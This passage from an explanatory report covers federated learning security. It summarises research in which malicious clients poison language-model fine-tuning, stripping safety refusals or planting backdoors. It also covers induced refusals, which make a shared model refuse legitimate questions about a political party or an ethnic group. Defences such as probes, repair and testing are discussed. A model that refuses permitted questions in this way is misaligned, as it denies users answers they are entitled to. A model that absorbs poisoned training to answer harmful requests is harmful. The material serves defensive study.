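Chance may explain some of the irregular results. A single malicious client among 100 takes part in five of the last 50 rounds on average, but two or nine would not be unusual. The researchers also implemented untargeted attacks but left out those results as incomplete. They did not publish every attack's settings, which makes the findings harder to reproduce.

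### Checking the odds

Two calculations in the paper are meant to show how unrealistic earlier assumptions were. The first concerns an attack that needs at least 4 malicious clients among the 10 selected. Chen and colleagues write that an attacker must compromise at least 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99 per cent chance of reaching that number.

That number is correct if the coordinator fills each of the ten places independently and can pick the same client twice. If it must pick ten different clients, 69 are enough. The probability is 99.1 per cent with 69 and 98.9 per cent with 68.

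This correction is small. Requiring near certainty in every round is a bigger problem. With only 10 malicious clients among the 100, at least four are selected together in about 0.8 per cent of rounds, or roughly 4 times in 500 rounds and 16 times in 2,000. Some attacks may also need fewer than four.

The second calculation concerns an attack that lasts five rounds in a row. A client has a 10 per cent chance of selection in each round, so the paper puts the chance of such an attack at 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent, and calls it "almost impossible". But this is the chance that one given client takes part in five given rounds. An attacker with ten clients needs only one of them in each round, and it need not be the same one:

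chance that none of the ten is selected = 90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91 ≈ 0.33

chance of at least one in a round ≈ 0.67

chance of at least one in each of five rounds ≈ 0.13

The result is about 13 per cent, more than 10,000 times the paper's figure. If the attackers can wait, they will get five such rounds in a row after about 20 rounds on average. Random selection therefore gives a group of attackers far more opportunities than the paper's example suggests, though the attack could still fail.

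### How many attackers to expect

The dispute over realism is older than TFLlib. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, pointed out that leading attacks assumed control of up to 25 per cent of clients. For an app with a billion installations, such as Gboard, that would mean controlling 250 million phones. The researchers tested much smaller shares, using untargeted attacks they had designed to be stronger than existing ones. The table shows percentage accuracy with plain averaging.

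| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients alter their data | 0.01% of clients alter their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude from this evidence that plain averaging is highly robust. The middle column supports that better than the last column, where one malicious client in 10,000 lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by ten percentage points. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With existing robust rules, accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent in most settings even when 1 per cent of clients were malicious, and norm bounding protected about as well as more elaborate rules. Limiting how much data each client may contribute also worked well against altered data.

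For federations of institutions, the researchers found that altered data had no effect even with plain averaging. They also considered altered updates unlikely there, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. They based this second claim on how institutions usually behave, not on an experiment. A single compromised hospital among ten would make up 10 per cent of the clients.

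Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, and Dang and colleagues argue, however, that defences judged against fixed attacks fare worse against attackers who adapt. TFLlib's simulations included no defences, so their results cannot be used to answer this objection. Shejwalkar and colleagues answer part of it because they adapted their attacks to the defences they tested, but they left out backdoors, the type that remained effective in some of TFLlib's practical tests. A low attack success rate in simulation is therefore a reason to choose low-overhead defences over elaborate ones, but a poor reason to omit defences altogether.

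### What the platforms offer

Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, nine from companies and five from universities. All 14 offer plain averaging, but the survey lists defences against poisoning only for IBM's platform, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower, which began at a university.

All three exceptions offer Krum, which lost almost half of its accuracy on non-IID data in the 2021 comparison, so an operator who switched it on might well switch it off after seeing the results. Two also offer Bulyan, which combines Krum with a trimmed mean and reached 81.1 per cent accuracy in that comparison.

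The survey covers what the software offers, which may differ from what operators use. It may also understate the protection available, because nine of the 11 platforms without a stated defence offer differential privacy. Differential privacy that clips each client's whole update, as Gboard's does, includes norm bounding. Some forms instead clip the effect of single training examples, which does not stop a malicious client from altering its update afterwards.

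The paper uses the same survey to argue that coordinators can often see individual updates, since more than half of the companies' nine platforms lack secure aggregation. But seven of the nine are intended for real deployment, not just simulation, and all seven list some cryptographic technique that can hide updates: secure aggregation, computation on encrypted data or joint computation by several parties. An operator using any of these seven may have to choose between hiding updates and inspecting them.

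### Hiding updates or inspecting them

With secure aggregation, the coordinator would learn only the sum of the updates, which is 10.0 in the example with the attacker. Five honest clients that each sent 2.0 would produce the same sum. The median is 0.3 in the first case and 2.0 in the second, so the coordinator cannot calculate the median from the sum alone. It cannot calculate the trimmed mean or apply Krum either.

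Dang and colleagues point out that differential privacy can also interfere with filtering, because clipping and noise make weak malicious signals harder to distinguish from ordinary differences between clients.

Several systems combine privacy with filtering. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) lists some that run rules similar to Multi-Krum while the updates stay hidden. These need a lot of computation because the rules require many comparisons and distance calculations. Another system filters updates inside a trusted execution environment, and another has each client prove that its hidden update meets a set condition, such as a maximum length.

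A coordinator that inspects updates and may reject them could reject a competitor's updates or falsely claim to have applied a filter. The other participants cannot check this without seeing the updates.

### Proving that the filter ran correctly

Lesaignoux and colleagues designed a protocol for this last problem and published it in September 2026. It uses cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment hides a number and prevents whoever made the commitment from changing that number later. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden numbers is true without revealing them.

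One round works as follows:

1. Each client scales its update to a standard length. It publishes a commitment to every parameter and to the original length on a public board where nobody can alter or delete entries. It sends the actual numbers to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator adds up the scaled updates to find their overall direction.
3. It compares each update's direction with this one and rejects updates whose similarity falls below a published threshold.
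4. It restores the original lengths of the remaining updates and averages them.
5. It publishes proofs that it calculated the similarities, applied the threshold and computed the average correctly, using every update submitted on time.

Step 3 uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, the two-parameter updates (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1), already scaled to length 1, add up to (2.4, 0.4). Their similarities to this sum are 0.99, 0.89, 0.72 and −0.16, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects the fourth.

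The researchers chose the cosine rule because it takes relatively little computation to prove. The steps in a proof must not reveal anything, so the proof has to allow for the worst case at every comparison. A proof for the median would have to cover sorting the clients' values separately for each parameter, and one for Krum would have to cover the distances between all pairs of clients. The cosine rule mainly needs sums, products and one threshold decision per client.

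### Accuracy and cost

The researchers tested the filter on handwriting, tweets and artificial data, using six attacks and making 10 to 40 per cent of clients malicious. The table shows the average loss of accuracy compared with FedAvg without an attack.

| Method | Average loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| FLAegis, the same group's earlier method | 1.8 |
| New verifiable filter | 2.7 |
| Median | 2.8 |
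| Krum, told the true number of attackers | 4.1 |
| Three other methods for detecting attackers | 10.4 to 21.9 |

Restricting the filter to operations that take little computation to prove thus lowered accuracy by about one percentage point compared with FLAegis. The difference from the median is too small to matter, so an operator who needs only robustness could use the median. The reason to choose the new filter is the proof. In the filter's worst reported case, with 40 per cent of clients malicious on the artificial data, accuracy fell from 92 to about 80 per cent.

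The six attacks tested did not include backdoors, which TFLlib found to be the most persistent. The filter checks only an update's direction, so an operator would need a separate limit on its length. The fourth update in the example could just as well have come from an honest client with unusual data.

The costs depend on the number of clients and the size of the model. The researchers estimated these times for one round on a rented server:

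| Clients | Parameters | Producing the proofs | Checking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 1.8 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 100 | 1 million | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

These figures apply only if the coordinator does not collude with clients that scale their updates incorrectly. If it might collude, each client has to supply its own proof, and checking these proofs takes another 28 minutes in the largest case.

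The proofs took up hundreds of megabytes in the researchers' smaller tests. In the largest case, a thousand clients with a million parameters each would publish a billion commitments per round. At the usual 33 bytes per commitment, the commitments alone would take up about 33 gigabytes.

Lesaignoux and colleagues propose the protocol for federations of institutions, such as hospitals that spend months collecting medical scans. Thirty rounds with 100 clients and a million parameters would add about 75 minutes of proving. A phone keyboard model trained for 3,000 rounds would need more than 60 days of proving, even with only 1,000 phones per round, unless several servers shared the work.

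### Who still sees the updates

The protocol hides updates from the public and from other clients, but the coordinator receives them unencrypted and could try to reconstruct clients' data from them. The researchers left out secure aggregation because they considered it too much for one paper to deal with malicious clients, a dishonest coordinator and a coordinator that tries to infer clients' data. For now, clients must trust the coordinator with their updates to get proof that it filtered them correctly.

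The proofs also hide which updates the coordinator rejected, and how many, from everyone else, including the clients that sent them. This is meant to deny attackers feedback. But a hospital with unusual patients could contribute to every round, have its update fall below the threshold each time, and never find out that the model had learned nothing from its data. Publishing the rejections would make the proofs simpler and give the hospital grounds to object, but it would also reveal to everyone, including attackers, which clients had failed the test.

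## Language models fine-tuned by many clients: what happens to their safety training

A language model that writes answers can fail by answering requests it should refuse, a failure the TFLlib simulations did not cover. Developers usually train such a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request to explain how to build a bomb. This safety training is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, so later training can undo it.

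In federated instruction tuning, clients jointly adapt an existing language model, each using its own examples of instructions and good answers. Hospitals might do this with medical questions that they are not allowed to pool. The coordinator cannot read the examples, so it cannot check whether they teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

### Low-rank adapters and the averaging error

Language models have billions of parameters, far too many to send in every round. Clients therefore usually train a low-rank adapter (LoRA). They leave the model's original weight matrices unchanged and learn a correction to each, which is the product of two thin matrices:

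new matrix = original matrix + constant × B × A

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Together they have 65,536 entries, 1/256 as many, and clients send only these.

The simplest way to combine adapters is to apply FedAvg to the A matrices and the B matrices separately. *FedIT*, an early method, does this, as *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) explains. But the result differs from the average of the clients' corrections, even when A and B are single numbers:

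| | B | A | B × A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Client 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The average correction is 5, but multiplying the averaged factors gives 2 × 2 = 4. For two equally weighted clients, the error is a quarter of the difference in B times the difference in A, here ¼ × 2 × 2 = 1. Averaging the factors can even erase a correction that both clients share. The factors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both produce a correction of 1, but their averages are zero. *PreLort* (2026) traces the error to products of one client's B with another client's A, and *CFLoRA* (2026) warns that it compounds from round to round.

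The error disappears if all clients have the same A or the same B. Several of the methods that *RBLA+* (2026) and *FedLoVA* (2026) review make use of this:

- FFA-LoRA fixes A at the start and trains only B. This makes the average exact and saves communication, but limits what the adapter can learn.
- RoLoRA alternates between training one factor and training the other.
- FedSA-LoRA trains both factors but combines only A. Each client keeps its own B, so there is no single finished model to test.
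- LoRA-FAIR still averages both factors, but the server adds a correction term.

Other methods work with the products. FLoRA stacks the clients' adapters and compresses the result, while *FraQ* (2026) computes a compressed version of the exact average without building the full matrix. Compression can discard information, since the average of ten rank-8 corrections can have a rank of up to 80. *CFLoRA* instead gives all clients a shared mask that makes separate averaging exact. All these methods make the combination more accurate, whether the clients' training examples are harmless or harmful.

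### Losing refusals without an attacker

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test. After training on only 100 harmless examples, some complied with up to 85.7 per cent of them, though their general knowledge suffered much less.

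Guo and colleagues found that the models still recognised harmful requests internally. A signal to refuse formed in the middle and late layers, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it near the output. This explains why a few safety examples could restore refusals, and why starting the answer with a refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful answers. LoRA slowed the damage in small training runs but helped less in larger ones.

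Screening the fine-tuning examples is unlikely to solve the problem. Guo and colleagues found that randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those that conflicted most with safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless-looking examples can pass toxicity filters. These experiments did not involve a federation, but averaging clients' updates would probably not cancel the effect, because honest clients' updates may all weaken refusals in the same way.

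Some honest clients also have unsuitable data, such as emails containing abuse. *FedDetox* (2026) calls this unintended poisoning and has devices clean their data before training. Another precaution is to keep training on safety examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of refusals as a form of forgetting. Its most successful method stores safety examples with the original model's output scores and penalises the new model for departing from those scores. This reduced harmful answers after training on both harmless and poisoned data, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, but it too was tested only outside a federation.

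### Three harmful clients out of ten

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) first raised the problem of deliberate attacks on safety in this setting in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. They simulated ten clients with 500 examples each, and the coordinator picked three clients in each of 100 rounds. Seven clients trained on ordinary conversations, and the other three on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which came from a public safety dataset or an existing language model.

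The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that an automated judge rated safe when the attack data came from the second source. LMSYS-Chat and WildChat are the conversation datasets that the honest clients used.

| Condition | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2% | 43.3% |
| Attack, plain averaging | 11.4% | 5.8% |
| Attack, best of six robust rules | 16.7% | 10.2% |
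| Attack, then repair | 83.1% | 72.5% |

To repair the model, the coordinator trained the finished adapter on 1,000 more examples, which paired harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones. This made the model safer than one trained without an attack, because training on the honest clients' conversations alone produced only limited caution. Helpfulness scores on LMSYS-Chat barely changed throughout, so testing only helpfulness would not have revealed the attack.

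According to the abstract, existing defences improved safety by at most 4 percentage points. The paper's tables include larger gains, one of them 15 points on a second measure based on detecting refusal phrases. Even so, no robust rule came close to restoring safety to its level without an attack.

The experiment began with the pre-trained Llama2-7B, before the developer's safety training. It therefore shows that attackers can keep a model from learning safe behaviour from other clients. Other work, such as that of Guo and colleagues, provides the evidence that fine-tuning can remove existing safety training.

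### Safe-FedLLM: reading the adapter for signs of harm

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classifier, called a probe, to detect harmful training from the adapter alone. The probe takes the changes in the B matrices of the model's first layer since the client began local training and joins them into one vector. It scales this vector to length 1, calculates a weighted sum of its entries and converts the sum into a probability that the update is malicious. Because of the scaling, the probability depends on the direction of the change but not its size.

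The researchers trained the probe in advance on labelled updates from a simulated federation. They then tested three ways of using it to reduce a suspicious client's weight in the average:

- The step-level version checks the adapter after each of a client's ten local training steps. The client's weight depends on the share of steps that look harmless, with recent rounds counting more.
- The client-level version checks only the final update and averages the client's scores over the rounds in which it took part.
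- The shadow-level version has each client train a second adapter solely for the probe to check. If three of ten steps look malicious, the client's weight falls to 0.7⁷, or about 8 per cent of its normal value.

If the clients in a round look too suspicious on average, the coordinator skips the round and keeps the old model.

The tests used Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, again with ten clients, three selected per round. The table shows the share of safe answers in tests with three malicious clients, LMSYS-Chat data and attack data from the public safety dataset.

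| Method | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 75.8% | 96.2% |
| Plain averaging | 14.8% | 44.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 11.4% | 43.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6% | 59.0% |
| DnC, a filter for unusual updates | 16.9% | 67.1% |
| Safe-FedLLM, step level | 76.4% | 58.5% |
| Safe-FedLLM, client level | 66.0% | 56.7% |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow level | 77.1% | 96.9% |

The shadow-level version did best on both models. The other two worked well on Llama, but on Qwen they did worse than DnC and slightly worse than Multi-Krum. With other combinations of data, they beat both rules on Qwen as well.

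Tao and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 20 to 50 per cent. On Llama with LMSYS-Chat, the shadow-level version kept at least 74 per cent of answers safe throughout. With WildChat and half the clients malicious, only 37 to 42 per cent of answers were safe, compared with about 53 per cent without an attack.

The probe made almost no mistakes at the shadow level. At the client level, it caught every malicious update but also flagged between 2.5 and 17 per cent of honest ones. These percentages are based on 60 updates per test, all from the same ten clients, which is too few to show how often the probe would wrongly penalise an honest institution with unusual data.

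Training took 2 hours 40 minutes instead of 2 hours 35 minutes. But the shadow-level version doubled the memory needed from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes, which may be too much for a small client.

### What the tests of Safe-FedLLM leave open

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the probe relies on clients starting from the same random adapter values used to train it. Each base model needs a new probe, and the probe becomes less reliable as the shared model changes. The step-level and client-level versions therefore fix each client's weight after 20 rounds. An attacker could behave well for those 20 rounds and then attack with its full weight for the remaining 80.

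The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. The shadow-level version would be especially exposed to them because the client trains the second adapter. A malicious client could train this adapter on harmless data and the real one on harmful data, unless something like a trusted execution environment proved that both used the same examples. The probe's training data came from the same collections as the attacks, although the researchers excluded overlapping examples, so its success on those attacks is weak evidence that it would work on unfamiliar ones.

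Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FCL*, retested the method on a sequence of four safety topics, from physical safety to digital security, with Llama-3.1-8B and three malicious clients out of ten. They measured the average share of safe answers on all topics learned so far:

| Method | After topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Topic 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 41.3% | 59.4% | 42.9% | 52.6% |
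| Safe-FedLLM, step level | 85.3% | 93.5% | 53.1% | 93.7% |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow level | 48.3% | 95.1% | 83.4% | 95.3% |
| Safe-FCL | 92.3% | 96.6% | 87.6% | 96.0% |

The shadow-level version was nearly perfect in the original tests, but after the first topic it was only seven points better than plain averaging. By the end it was within a point of the new method. Ma and colleagues have an interest in making their own system look good, but an operator who released the model after the first topic would have released an unsafe one. Safe-FCL updates its detector for each topic, which requires examples of both honest and malicious updates.

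### A shared model that refuses too much

Attackers can also contribute data that makes a shared model refuse legitimate questions about a chosen topic or group of people, as Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) showed in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*. When 10 per cent of clients contributed such data, the model refused an average of 59 per cent of questions on the targeted topics, but fewer than 10 per cent of unrelated ones.

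In a test with two malicious clients out of ten, the model refused 95 per cent of questions about a political party. Four defences, including Multi-Krum, left the refusal rate above 90 per cent. The model's general safety score was 92.5, compared with 95 without an attack, and its helpfulness score was almost unchanged. An operator who checked only those two scores would probably release the model.

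The researchers applied the same idea to a medical chatbot outside a federation. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, the chatbot refused 23 per cent of questions when the patient belonged to the targeted ethnic group, but few of the same questions when the patient did not.

### Whether harmful updates resemble honest ones

Ye and colleagues argue that filters fail because training on harmful answers resembles ordinary instruction tuning. In both cases, the model learns to follow an instruction and answer in detail. When they compared updates from ten clients with different kinds of data, the malicious updates did not form a separate group, and Krum wrongly excluded two honest clients.

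Tao and colleagues nevertheless separated the two kinds with a simple weighted sum. An example with two-parameter updates shows how both findings can be true. Suppose honest clients send (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and attackers send (9, 3) and (−9, 3). The first parameter reflects the topic of the client's data and the second reflects harmful training. The honest updates are 20 apart, but each has an attacker only about 3 away. A rule based on distance therefore groups attackers with honest clients, while a weighted sum that uses only the second parameter separates them perfectly. *FedLNS* (2026) makes a similar point about large language models, where normal variation between honest clients can hide malicious changes.

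The experiments also put the robust rules at a disadvantage. With three malicious clients among ten and three selected per round, attackers outnumber honest clients in 18 per cent of rounds, and a median cannot help in those rounds. With three updates and one expected attacker, Krum's formula leaves no neighbours to compare each update with. Al Mamun and colleagues, who had all ten clients report in every round, say that existing defences did stop attacks that used a trigger phrase to obtain harmful answers.

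The resemblance argument is stronger for induced refusals. Al Mamun and colleagues found that updates inducing refusals lay closer to the previous shared model than honest updates did. A model that already refuses some requests needs to change very little to refuse one more topic. A classifier trained on poisoned adapters, including some that induced refusals on other topics, rated all ten of their refusal-inducing test adapters as harmless. Ye and colleagues' claim therefore describes induced refusals well, but it is too broad for attacks that produce harmful answers, which a trained probe can detect.

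### Filtering, repairing or testing

A filter can keep a harmful update out of the model, but it needs access to individual updates, which conflicts with the usual form of secure aggregation. A probe like Safe-FedLLM's also needs labelled examples of the attack. Filtering cannot stop a model from losing its refusals when there is no attacker, because the updates responsible come from honest clients with harmless data.

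Repair needs only the shared model and a suitable set of examples, so it works with secure aggregation and regardless of who caused the damage. How well it works depends on the examples. In Ye and colleagues' test with LMSYS-Chat and generated attack data, examples from an existing dataset raised the share of safe answers from 11 to 34 per cent, while examples written by another language model raised it to 83 per cent. With WildChat, repair using the model-written examples lowered the helpfulness score from 4.40 to 4.13.

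*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that repairing models by retraining them usually restored some of their safety, with a slight loss of usefulness, but made some models less safe. *TRACE* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between safety and usefulness across a range of repair methods. Later rounds of training may undo a repair. Repair also does not reliably remove induced refusals. In a test outside a federation, Al Mamun and colleagues trained poisoned models on 1,000 ordinary examples about cricket, and after 150 passes the models still refused 19 to 27 per cent of questions on the targeted topics.

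Whoever chooses the repair examples also decides what the model will refuse. A coordinator could use them to make the model refuse a legitimate topic, as a malicious client could, and the clients would have no say in the choice unless the federation's rules gave them one.

Testing before release can keep a bad version from users and shows whether a repair worked, but it does not fix the model. The result also depends on the measure. Without any attack, Ye and colleagues' WildChat model scored 79 per cent on the search for refusal phrases and 43 per cent with the automated judge. An operator who required 70 per cent would release the model under the first measure and reject it under the second.

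Detecting induced refusals requires different tests, such as asking the same question about several groups and comparing how often the model refuses. An operator can do this for groups and topics it considers likely targets, but not for every possible one. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a peer-to-peer network in which each node tests a neighbour's adapter by measuring how often a model with that adapter refuses a set of prompts, instead of inspecting the adapter's parameters.

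For most federations, repairing the model and then testing it is a better starting point than filtering updates. This also addresses cases where fine-tuning on harmless data makes the model lose its refusals, which needs no attacker and may well be the more common problem. A filter is a useful addition where the coordinator is allowed to see individual updates and has good reason to expect a particular attack.

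### Whether the results apply to larger models

The main federated experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models may be no harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that almost the same number of poisoned examples planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden harmful behaviour more easily than one with 1.5 billion.

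Some evidence points in the other direction. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), models learned a planted preference during pretraining and were then instruction-tuned on clean data. The smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. These models are all far smaller than those in the federated experiments, and they were poisoned before instruction tuning, whereas malicious clients poison the instruction tuning itself.

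It is also unclear whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough in a larger federation, where averaging reduces each client's weight. Ye and colleagues found that their attack still worked with 50 and 100 clients, but they kept the share of malicious clients at 30 per cent, so the number of attackers grew with the federation.

The vulnerability probably carries over to larger models, but the measured rates and the ranking of defences may not. DnC's advantage over plain averaging was 2 percentage points on Llama and 23 on Qwen, even though the two models are similar in size. An operator using a larger model would have to repeat the tests on it and, for Safe-FedLLM, train a new probe.

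## Nuclear laboratories and police agencies: agreements and gates between institutions

Institutions that know each other can agree in writing on who runs the coordinator, who sees the updates and who may use the finished model. Google decides all of this alone for its keyboard, but hospitals, banks, laboratories and police forces have to negotiate it, and the law sometimes forbids them to let certain information leave a region or country. Three US nuclear weapons laboratories dealt with these matters in a memorandum of understanding. Researchers in Germany and Indonesia have proposed a stricter system for police agencies, in which software checks each update before it may cross a border.

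### One language model from three laboratories

Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore are the laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Each holds data it can't easily share with the other two, and commercial language models often answer questions about their work poorly. According to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), the laboratories spent about a year building a shared prototype model called Chandler. The project aims to shorten the modernisation of nuclear weapons, which takes over a decade, according to its web page, Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*.

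Carlson (2026) describes the technical work in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, slides from August 2026. The team started from Meta's Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, later added a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, and trained them further on new text. Each laboratory trains its copy with Torchtitan, an open-source library from Meta, which runs on both the NVIDIA processors at Sandia and Los Alamos and the AMD processors of Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer. NVFlare, NVIDIA's federated learning software, collects the parameters from the three sites, averages them and sends the result back for the next round.

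The team also considered swarm learning, in which a randomly chosen client does the averaging. For the larger models, the team uses FedAvg with a fixed coordinator, because averaging requires several copies of the model in memory and the client machines have little memory to spare. Carlson puts one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model at about 130 gigabytes with 32-bit numbers, but that figure fits 16-bit numbers. At 32 bits, or four bytes per parameter, a copy takes up 280 gigabytes, which would roughly double the memory needed for averaging.

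To compare federated training with training on pooled data, the team needed text it was free to pool. It used scientific papers posted on arXiv since January 2024, after the Llama models' training data ends. The papers contained roughly 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which the team divided three ways. Each run made two passes over the data, and the federated runs spread these over eight rounds. The table gives the training time in hours.

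| Model | All data in one place | Sandia's third alone | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 | 7 | 11 |
| 8 billion parameters | 45 | 15 | 28 |
| 70 billion parameters | 38 | 12 | Still in progress |

The largest model trained faster than the middle one because it had 64 processors instead of four. With three sites working in parallel, an ideal federation would take about as long as Sandia needed for its own third. The federated runs took 4 hours longer than that for the small model and 13 hours longer for the middle one, though jobs may have spent some of the extra time waiting in a queue.

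### What the laboratories have not published

These figures cover only training time. Carlson gives no quality scores for the federated or pooled models, although public papers were used so that the two could be compared. According to the slides, reinforcement learning with another language model as the judge improved performance but required far more training resources. The slides give no figures for this either.

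Even less is public about the laboratories' own data. Sandia's first batch contained about 150 million tokens, and the three laboratories' shares were unequal. Neither the article nor the slides include the text of the memorandum, results from training on this data, or a test of whether the model repeats passages from it.

It is also unclear how sensitive the prototype's data was. *Industry Use Cases*, a page in NVIDIA's NVFlare documentation, describes the three systems as classified. The Sandia Lab News article does not say this about the prototype, though it quotes an NNSA official on the future need to train on classified data. Carlson writes of proprietary data.

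### Why sharing parameters needs permission

The memorandum is an agreement between the executives who run the NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme at the three laboratories. Jen Gaudioso, who directs the programme at Sandia, said it put the rules for managing data and transferring model parameters (weights) into a single document.

The laboratories need a rule for transferring weights because the weights may carry sensitive information. The shared model is derived from the laboratories' documents, and a model can memorise its training text, so a laboratory that receives the shared model may also receive pieces of the others' documents. Sandia Lab News lists preventing memorisation as a subject for further research.

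Carlson's diagram places the coordinator on a login node, the part of a supercomputer where users sign in, and this node appears to be at Sandia. The node's operator can examine each laboratory's parameters before the coordinator averages them, unless some further protection hides them.

Secure aggregation would help less here than it does among hundreds of phones. Suppose the three laboratories send 3, 5 and 4, and the coordinator learns only the total of 12. The laboratory that sent 3 can subtract its own value from the total and learn that the other two sent a combined 9. If one of those two misses a round, the subtraction gives the remaining laboratory's exact value. In a federation this small, the members have to agree on what the operator may keep and examine.

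### Where the coordinator can run

The coordinator has to stay reachable from the first round to the last, which is difficult on a supercomputer, where jobs wait in a queue and get processors for a limited time. A coordinator run as such a job might start before its clients or shut down halfway through training. The NNSA laboratories therefore run it on login nodes, which are always on but shared with other users. Carlson reports that keeping memory use low there was critical.

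Wright, Day and colleagues (2026), in *Placing the Control Plane*, studied this problem on three British supercomputers: Isambard-AI and Isambard 3 in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Bristol's usage rules forbid long-running services on login nodes. The researchers separated two programs that have to run continuously. The coordinator receives updates and control messages but no raw data, so it can run anywhere that all members accept. The program that controls training at each site holds the site's credentials and has access to its data, so it has to run inside that site.

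The coordinator ran on a small rented machine in Amazon's London data centre. It accepted connections only from the known network addresses of the three supercomputers, and each site also had to present a certificate issued for the federation. The sites opened all the connections, so none had to accept incoming ones. Clients at the NNSA laboratories also open the connection to their coordinator.

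The rented machine was on neutral ground, but the Bristol centre, which runs two of the three supercomputers, administered the coordinator, so the operator was not neutral. Wright and colleagues write that the members of a federation with sensitive data would have to decide who operates the coordinator and who may access the updates. Renting a machine elsewhere does not settle either question, and it may add another party the members have to trust, the cloud provider.

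The test trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for eight rounds. The two systems with graphics processors finished their part of each round in seconds, then waited about nine minutes for Isambard 3, which has none. They were idle for nearly 90 per cent of the run, when other users could have used their processors. The researchers had chosen very unequal machines, so a typical federation should waste less time. Even so, an agreement between institutions with different equipment should specify who pays for idle time.

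Sites could release their processors after every round, but they would then have to queue again for the next. This also requires a control program that keeps running between rounds. Wright and colleagues propose hosting it on a separate service platform beside the queue, but have not tested this. Carlson would prefer to relax the synchronisation, because the server and clients have to stay in step throughout a run even though they are busy for only a very small part of it, and this causes failures in large runs.

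### Joining, leaving and owning the model

Most existing federations of institutions rely on contracts. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who had worked on such projects, mainly in healthcare and finance. Ten worked for federated learning platform providers, seven were researchers, and four worked for organisations that own the data. The interviews took place between May and September 2025 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each.

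All the projects ran under legal contracts, which covered terms such as the training procedure, the data each member had to supply, use of the model, and penalties. Every deployment had a single trusted coordinator, usually the member that led the group, though a platform provider handled some of the tasks. In one larger group, an "inner circle" of more experienced members led and the others were content to follow. A contract gives members a means of redress if another member sends a poisoned update, but it does not prevent this from happening.

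The member with the least data often gains the most from a shared model, which larger members may consider unfair. Most groups avoid this problem because federations tend to form among organisations of similar size that contribute roughly equal amounts, and all of them receive the finished model. Researchers have designed methods for calculating the value of each contribution, but the members and platforms in the study did not actively consider them. The NNSA laboratories have unequal shares of data, but the same government agency is behind them all, which probably makes an uneven exchange easier to accept.

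Leaving is harder, because each round of FedAvg builds on the last and nobody can simply subtract a former member's contribution. Some of the researchers interviewed want members to be able to withdraw theirs. One option is for each member to train a separate model and for the group to merge the models only once, so that it can later remove one. Members would also have to agree on whether a departing member may keep using the shared model, since it already has a copy.

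Each new version raises again the question of who owns the model. A bank's existing rules may require it to approve a model before use and monitor it afterwards. In a federation, every member may need to approve each new version, and some may object to outsiders being able to change a model they depend on. Members may also have legal duties as joint developers.

### Why few institutions federate

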